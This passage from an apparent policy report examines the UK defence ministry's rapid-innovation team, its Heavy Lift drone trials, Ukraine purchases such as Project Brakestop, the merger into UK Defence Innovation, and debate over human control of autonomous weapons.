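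Beyond the hackathon, FCG also helped staff the AI centre. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre says its core team came from FCG, Defence Digital (which runs the ministry's computer systems) and a division of Dstl. It does not say how many people FCG sent or what they worked on. The only publicly known work the two did together was on robots.

### The Heavy Lift Challenge

The Royal Navy uses helicopters to move spare parts and other small loads between ships, which is expensive and ties up a crew. Its chief technology officer, Brigadier Dan Cheesman, suggested that drones could take over some of these flights. The aim was to lift 300 kg within three years. Forty companies entered the first competition and twelve were shortlisted, according to Savage in *SMi MRAS 2022*.

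FCG and the Navy chose a vertical take-off drone from Malloy Aeronautics and the Windracers Ultra, a small fixed-wing aircraft. Each company received £300,000 to develop its design. In the first trials, in November 2021, both aircraft could deliver more than 100 kg, and Malloy's T400 carried 150 kg for about 40 minutes.

The second trials, in 2022, were harder. Malloy's larger T-600 flew with 250 kg, close to the target. The Ultra dropped 100 kg on a mock-up of an aircraft carrier's deck 1,000 km away, according to the Royal Navy (2022). DE&S's *Heavy Lift Challenge* describes the 1,000 km only as a capability of the aircraft. DE&S called the aircraft autonomous, apparently meaning they could fly a delivery by themselves, and did not mention using AI to recognise objects. Cheesman thought the Navy might have the evidence to start buying in as little as two months.

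It took more than three years for a Malloy drone to be cleared for front-line use. That drone, the T-150, was a smaller model that carries 68 kg, less than a quarter of the original goal. Nine went to the Indo-Pacific with the Navy's carrier group in 2025, where they made the Navy's first drone delivery between ships. By then they had landed on deck nearly 150 times in a little over 20 hours of flying, according to Malloy Aeronautics' *T-150 delivers historic first for Royal Navy* (2025), so a typical flight probably lasted less than ten minutes. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that the drone still needs a crew of two.

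Simpson (2025) reports in *T-150 Heavy-Lift UAS Declared Ready for Front-Line Operations by Royal Navy* that the T-150 received its Release to Service, the formal permission for front-line units to use it, in September 2025 after two years of joint development. The UK Defence Journal reported that the Navy also flew a Malloy drone from the moving patrol ship HMS Trent.

This is the clearest British success among the team's public projects, though it is uncertain how much FCG contributed. Malloy received money and gained experience with the Navy through the challenge. But the challenge tested models other than the T-150, and neither Malloy nor the Navy has said how much it contributed to that drone. BAE Systems bought Malloy in February 2024, which must also have made it easier to support a fleet.

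Permission to fly a drone does not come with money to buy it. In 2025 Gavin expected a programme of record for vertical take-off drones, subject to the government's defence review, but that programme would not have covered the fixed-wing Ultra. Drone Wars UK's *An Overview of British Drone and Drone Development Programmes* still listed the next steps as awaiting a decision. Meanwhile, the UK Ministry of Defence also used the framework for a task on long-endurance surveillance drones at sea, which appears in its *710012464* (2024).

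### Buying for Ukraine

FCI also bought and developed equipment for Ukraine. The Drone Capability Coalition, an initiative to find and buy such equipment, advertised competitions on the ministry's sourcing portal. Gavin mentioned these competitions to DSEI as one way for companies to work with FCI, so the team seems to have handled at least some of the coalition's buying.

Taskforce Kindred, the ministry's own group for arming Ukraine, ran Project Brakestop. Taskforce Hirst, which DE&S facilitated, dealt mainly with maintenance and repair. It encouraged small British firms to work with the Ukrainian military, learn its needs and improve their products. Gavin described Hirst's work with approval but did not say that FCI ran it.

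Gavin also said in March 2025 that half a billion pounds had gone to uncrewed systems for Ukraine "this year alone", probably meaning 2024-25, and that the amount could double in the next financial year. This was an allocation for Ukraine, not FCI's budget, and Gavin did not say how much of it the team would spend. The allocation was two and a half times what FCG spent on all its equipment in 2022-23.

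The ministry as a whole delivered about 95,000 drones to Ukraine between July 2024 and December 2025, according to the minister Luke Pollard (2025) in *Unmanned Air Systems*. It received just over 1,500 uncrewed systems itself in the last year of that period. The numbers are not directly comparable, because many of Ukraine's drones are cheap and last for one flight, but the ministry could clearly buy drones in bulk when it had the money and a customer who needed them immediately.

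DE&S directly credited FCI with one kind of weapon, the one-way attack drone. It said the team had used the 3-2-1 model to develop these drones over several months instead of years, with fewer people and less money. The work had been for Ukraine so far. DE&S did not name the drones or their makers, or say how many reached the front.

### Project Brakestop

Brakestop was a competition to build a cheap weapon that could hit targets far behind Russian lines. The ministry calls such a weapon a one-way effector. It sits somewhere between a drone and a cruise missile, and uses parts that have become cheap because so many drones now need them, as Scott, in *Special Report*, explains. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK accelerates long-range strike capability for Ukraine*, published on 22 June 2026, set out the requirements:

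- a range of at least 500 km, from a launcher on the ground
- a warhead of at least 225 kg
- a speed above 600 km/h
- a price of about £400,000 each, without the warhead
- production of at least 20 a month, within months of an order.

Companies sent in 27 bids and pitched their ideas to officials in February 2025. Six won contracts of about £5 million each to build prototypes in seven months. By December three remained: MBDA, which makes the Storm Shadow missile; MGI Engineering, a Formula 1 specialist with no previous defence contract; and Rotron Aerospace, another small firm. Their weapons are called Crossbow, TigerShark and SkyLance, according to Quwa's *Project Brakestop* (2026). All three flew at a test range in the Hebrides.

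Each company then received a second contract of about £15 million for 15 improved weapons, with launchers and support vehicles. The ministry gives no total, but the six first contracts add up to about £30 million and the three second contracts to about £45 million, or £75 million in all. The second phase cost about £1 million per weapon, but that includes development and vehicles, so it doesn't show whether the £400,000 target can be met.

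The ministry had not yet placed a production order, according to Großwald's *Britain Picks MBDA, MGI and Rotron for Project Brakestop* (2026). At the minimum production rate and the target price, a year's output from a single production line would cost £96 million excluding warheads, more than both development phases combined.

The ministry said that the companies had gone from drawing board to flight test in less than a year, which is roughly right if counted from their pitches. On 12 December 2025, flight trials were still "due to start soon", according to Pollard's *Guided Weapons* (2025). That was 13 months after the ministry's launch date of November 2024. In an interview with DSEI, Gavin dated the launch to September 2024, which would make it 15 months, though either is fast for a weapon of this size. One date may refer to the first approach to industry and the other to the formal competition,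 but nobody has explained the difference.

The published requirements do not mention autonomy, but a weapon that flies 500 km almost certainly has to navigate by itself most of the way. The ministry has not said whether any of the three uses AI to recognise its target.

FCI's role in Brakestop is unclear. The ministry says that Taskforce Kindred launched the project, and thanks a combined team that included Dstl, several military units and QinetiQ, without naming FCI. But Gavin presented Brakestop as an example of FCI's interest in one-way effectors, and DE&S credited FCI with attack drones for Ukraine. Kindred's method also seems similar to FCG's. Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly told MPs that under Kindred "you buy, you try and you scale", the UK Defence Journal reported, and FCG had given its own approach almost the same name in 2021.

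FCI most likely helped to set up or run the early competition on Kindred's behalf. There is no proof that it led the project, and it had been part of UKDI for five months by the time the weapons flew.

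## How well did it work, and what became of it?

Whether FCI worked depends on how quickly it got equipment to users with a problem, how many trials led to purchases in quantity, what the ministry got for its money, how easily small firms could win work, and how safely the team used autonomous machines. The ministry published scattered evidence about single projects but no overall results, so any verdict can only be rough.

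### The evidence on results

FCG's speed depends on whether it is measured to a first trial or to clearance for the front line. The team got robot dogs to soldiers two months after the Army spotted a gap, but only for a trial. A Malloy cargo drone took more than three years to get from the Heavy Lift trials to front-line clearance.

FCG's purchase from Coptrz took 65 days from the deadline for bids to the start of the contract. The US Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with technology companies, aims to award a prototype agreement in 60 to 90 days and takes 120 on average, according to Pia Hüsch and Linus Terhorst of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in *Same, Same but Different?* (2025). FCG's time looks competitive, but it was for one order of finished drones, and the American unit may start counting earlier.

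DE&S's *Delivering change to drive excellence* presented FCI mainly as a way to get new technology to the armed forces faster by applying lessons from Ukraine. It reported that a different team, the Digital Engineering Centre, cut the time to one project's decision point from three years to five weeks. It gave nothing as precise for FCI's attack drones, so outsiders can't check how much time FCI saved.

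The ministry has not published a list of trials with their outcomes, so the share that led to bulk orders is unknown, but it was probably low. Across the ministry, most spending on uncrewed systems also went on research and development. Pollard told Parliament in April 2026 that this made up over £300 million of the roughly £450 million spent, excluding Ukraine.

A low share doesn't necessarily mean the trials failed, since they were partly meant to weed out bad products. But the ministry rarely explained why it had dropped a product, so outsiders can't tell whether a drone was sensibly rejected or was good but nobody had the money to buy it. This also makes value for money hard to judge, because a proper estimate would have to include the bad purchases that the trials prevented. The ministry has not published such an estimate.

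The main evidence on access for small firms is Gavin's statement that they had won most of the team's recent work. Gavin did not say whether that meant most of the contracts or most of the money, which could differ because one big contract can be worth more than dozens of small ones.

### Auditors and MPs

The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, does not appear to have assessed the team. Its closest report, published in September 2024, was on military aid for Ukraine. In Defence Equipment & Support's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025), the chief executive, Andy Start, welcomed that report for recognising DE&S's contribution, but the credit was for the whole organisation. Start also listed the year's innovation successes as the Digital Engineering Centre, the Typhoon radar prototype and a directed energy weapon. The list did not include FCI, which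 was in its last full year.

Parliament's committees have examined the ministry at a similarly general level. The Defence Committee questioned Rupert Pearce, the official in charge of procurement, in March 2026 for *MoD Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2026). The Public Accounts Committee held a session with him that July, recorded in *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* (2026). Neither committee is known to have published findings about FCI.

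The lack of scrutiny is understandable, because auditors had bigger concerns than a small team that bought robots by the dozen. By the government's own count, 47 of the 49 major defence projects it inherited in 2024 were late or over budget. But this leaves the people who ran the team's projects as the main source on how well those projects went.

### Too many innovation bodies

Outside critics mostly criticised the system around the team. techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) repeated the trade association's long-standing complaint that the ministry had too many separate innovation bodies, which made its development and buying of technology disjointed and inefficient. Hüsch and Terhorst described hubs, centres and task forces scattered across the commands, the ministry's head office, Dstl, DE&S and other departments. Critics had argued that these units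 had too little common direction to change how the ministry bought things at scale.

Neither techUK nor the RUSI researchers singled out FCI, but the criticism about duplication fits some of its work. The Army had separate schemes for first-person-view drones and ground robots, so a small company with a good robot could reasonably have been unsure which team to approach.

Another of Hüsch and Terhorst's criticisms applies less well to FCI. They pointed out that a defence project can take five or six years from bid to delivery, by which time a start-up may have gone out of business waiting for its first payment. FCI's 3-2-1 model helped with the early part of that wait by paying companies while they were still developing a product, but it could not help with the later wait for a bulk order from a command.

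The ministry largely accepted the criticism of fragmentation and responded with a merger. Hüsch and Terhorst welcomed a single point of contact but warned that a central body can commit everyone to the same mistake, while independent hubs waste some money but try different ideas with different companies. This is a serious objection. In the Heavy Lift Challenge, for example, the Navy's specific problem was moving stores between ships, and a central office looking for one cargo drone to suit all the forces might have chosen something that could not land on a deck.

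### The merger into UKDI

The government's Strategic Defence Review, a ten-year plan for the armed forces published on 2 June 2025, recommended a single innovation agency. The ministry launched that agency, UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), on 1 July. It combined FCI with DASA, the commands' innovation hubs and the Defence Innovation Unit (a head office team with the same name as the American unit). *UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) agency is formed, UK Strategic Command renamed* (Molinelli, 2025) lists DE&S's contribution as Futures Lab.

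In the Ministry of Defence's *Launch of new body to harness innovative tech*, ministers promised at least £400 million a year that would not be cut to pay for other things. They also promised companies a clear path from prototype to manufacturing at scale, the stage at which most of FCI's projects had failed.

UKDI had two advantages over FCI. It had its own money, and according to techUK it would direct and fund the commands' innovation units. UKDI would agree priorities with a new Military Strategic Headquarters, which sits above the commands, instead of leaving each command to set its own requirements.

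UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025) records that ministers placed UKDI in the National Armaments Director Group, the new part of the ministry responsible for procurement. DE&S joined the same group and completed its integration on 1 April 2026, though it remained an executive agency for a further year. The group also took over the equipment money. The Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires* reports that the group combined eight procurement budgets into one. A team with a successful prototype therefore now has to seek funding from the centre, which has more money but also more people asking for it, rather than from a single command.

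UKDI was supposed to be fully operational by July 2026. On 30 June 2026 the government launched the Ministry of Defence's long-delayed spending plan, the *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which said that UKDI would be fully operational the next day and would "continue to mature processes and ways of working". The ministry is not known to have confirmed afterwards that UKDI met the target.

It is also unclear whether UKDI ever got a chief executive. Industry-day slides in Morgan's *SDSC Welcome* show that the ministry was still recruiting one in early 2026, and no appointment is publicly known. EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the ministry instead named Reeves, from the consultancy Deloitte, as its first Director General Innovation. Reeves, a former infantry officer who has also worked for Microsoft, would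 oversee UKDI, Dstl and two smaller bodies, with about 4,800 people in all. The hundred or so who had worked in FCI would make up about 2 per cent of them.

### What survived

Gavin stayed and, according to the ministry's biography, is now deputy director of UKDI for "Prove and Exploit" and head of technology transition, which means getting tested technology into use. Gavin still promotes spiral development. UKDI's other half, "Find and Grow", seems to continue DASA's work of finding companies and giving them early support.

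Futures Lab also survived. In February 2026 Morgan's slides still listed it as a route into UKDI for companies. They could apply through QinetiQ or through a ministry mailbox whose address contained FCG, the initials of a name the team had dropped two years earlier.

It is less clear how much of FCI's programme continued. Gavin was due to brief companies in April 2026 on five investment themes for 2026-27, worth about £200 million, according to techUK's *UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) investment priorities with James Gavin* (2026). That is half of UKDI's annual budget. The public invitation did not name the themes.

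There is more detail about the first year. In the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid £140 million boost for drone and counter-drone tech*, published in December 2025, officials said that UKDI would put over £142 million into drones and defences against them. About £30 million of this was for counter-drone technology. The recipients included 20 small or medium-sized firms, 11 very small ones and two academic institutions. The ministry named five projects:

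- over £25 million for Excalibur, an uncrewed submarine for the Navy
- £20 million for laser weapons
- £12 million for an uncrewed aircraft that another aircraft launches in flight
- £7.5 million for a full-sized uncrewed helicopter
- £5 million for prototypes such as drones to support the Army's Apache helicopters.

These add up to about £70 million, half of the total, and look little like FCI's usual work of giving soldiers a few small drones to try. They also don't fit well with the emphasis on small firms. The helicopter is almost certainly Proteus, which Leonardo, one of Europe's largest defence companies, designed and built at Yeovil. Most of the named projects were still in development. Yet six months later, in *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation* (2026), the ministry described the same £142 million as an investment "to scale up production".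 Some of the unnamed half may have gone on production, but the public examples don't support that description.

UK Defence Innovation's (UKDI's) public competitions in late 2026 resembled DASA's work more than FCI's. On its website, UKDI invited ideas for detecting toxic gas in crowded places, for better optical sensors and for battlefield power supplies. One call, for counter-drone equipment to take "from development to deployment", was closer to what FCI used to do.

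### Who does what now

The merger did not put all of the ministry's fast buying in one place. At least four kinds of organisation now handle some part of a new drone's route into service:

| Body | Main job | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| UKDI | Finds, funds and tests new technology | Director General Innovation |
| Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre | Helps the forces adopt drones and other uncrewed systems | Director General Innovation |
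| Commercial X | Places contracts for new technology, up to £50 million and within two years | Director General Commercial and Industry |
| Delivery portfolios | Buy equipment in quantity and support it, partly through former DE&S teams | Portfolio directors |

In principle, UKDI could pay for a prototype, Commercial X could help a command place an early order, and a portfolio could then buy five hundred. The ministry planned 13 portfolios. According to Morgan's slides, their directors would be able to move money and people between projects, or stop work altogether. A director who liked a successful prototype could therefore take money from something less useful to fund it, without waiting for the next spending plan.

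The boundary between UKDI and Commercial X is less clear. techUK expected UKDI to handle purchases in the ministry's fastest category, which allows three months. But Commercial X, a team set up in 2022, also exists to buy innovation quickly. It specialises in contracts and works for teams across defence. It has written simpler terms for small companies and opened a supplier list that firms can join at any time, rather than waiting for a framework to reopen.

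Commercial X has also published the sort of results that FCI did not. By January 2026 it had signed 650 contracts, and 465 small and medium-sized suppliers had won work worth £336 million, according to Morgan's slides. It said it was 47 per cent faster than the average for similar purchases. Commercial X chose its own comparison, and a signed contract doesn't mean a soldier has received anything useful. Even so, Parliament could ask for the same figures every year and see whether they improved.

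The Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre's subject overlaps heavily with FCI's old robotics work. The centre is in Swindon, where the ministry also opened what it calls Europe's largest drone testing centre in June 2026. There is also an Uncrewed Systems Taskforce, a small business office, and Taskforce Kindred for Ukraine. Reeves's appointment brought the Uncrewed Systems Centre and UKDI under one manager, which should help, but techUK's complaint about fragmentation still applies.

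### The Defence Investment Plan

The 2026 plan set aside more than £5 billion for drones and other autonomous systems over four years. This included £1.5 billion for a Navy that mixes crewed and uncrewed vessels, and £1.6 billion for Army drones and ASGARD, a project that uses AI to find and strike targets faster. A year earlier, in the Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, ministers had promised just over £4 billion for autonomous systems.

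UKDI gets £1.6 billion of the four-year defence budget of £298 billion, or about half of one per cent. That is £400 million a year until 2030, so far no more than the minimum originally promised, and inflation will reduce what it can buy. It is still far more than FCI had. It would pay for plenty of prototypes and small batches, but if UKDI finds several weapons worth ordering in bulk, most of the money for those orders will have to come from elsewhere.

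Two of the plan's financial rules affect that next step. The Ministry of Defence left some spending between 2030 and 2035 unallocated so that it could respond to new threats and technology. That money could pay for a drone that appears after the Army has settled its budget, but 2030 is a long way off for a company that needs an order now. The ministry also said it would start work on a new capability only once it could show that it could afford all of it. That should prevent false promises to companies, but it could also leave a promising prototype at the edge of the valley of death while officials look for the money. The pause in the STOKES mortar project shows how easily that happens.

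The National Audit Office's *Affordability of the MoD's Investment Plan* (2026) outlines a study that may eventually test whether the ministry can pay for its commitments, and its *Defence Reform* outlines another on the reorganisation. Political support is less certain than the plan assumed. The plan named the defence secretary as "innovation champion", but the post of defence secretary changed hands twice that summer, from John Healey to Dan Jarvis and then to Wes Streeting.

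### Autonomy and human control

Drone Wars UK objects to the whole direction of this spending. In its *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), Chris Cole called the amounts "eye-watering" and complained that the government was cutting other budgets while military spending rose. He counted £5 billion for drones, over £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons. The group also campaigns against "killer robots", weapons that could choose and attack people without a human decision, and titled its 2022 assessment of the ministry's AI policy *Fine Words, Few Assurances*.

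Since 2022 the ministry has said that people must stay involved, to a degree that suits the context, whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target. It says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Critics say, with some reason, that "suits the context" is too loose. One operator with six drones can think about each target if the drones find one an hour, but may approve whatever the software suggests if they find one every few seconds. The plan promises faster decisions about striking targets, which makes this concern harder to dismiss.

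JSP 936, a ministry-wide directive on making AI dependable, set out more detailed rules in November 2024. It requires teams to assess the ethical and safety risks of an AI system, test it throughout its life and make clear who is responsible for it. Senior officers across the ministry have to answer for the use of AI.

By then FCI had only about eight months left as a separate team. Its best-known trials with AI, the drone swarm in 2022 and the robot dogs in 2023, took place after the ministry had adopted the broader policy but before JSP 936 existed. No published record shows how the team applied either the policy or JSP 936. The Military Aviation Authority's approval of the swarm is the clearest public evidence of an outside safety check, but it covered only whether one person could fly six drones safely, and not whether the software could tell a soldier from a farmer.
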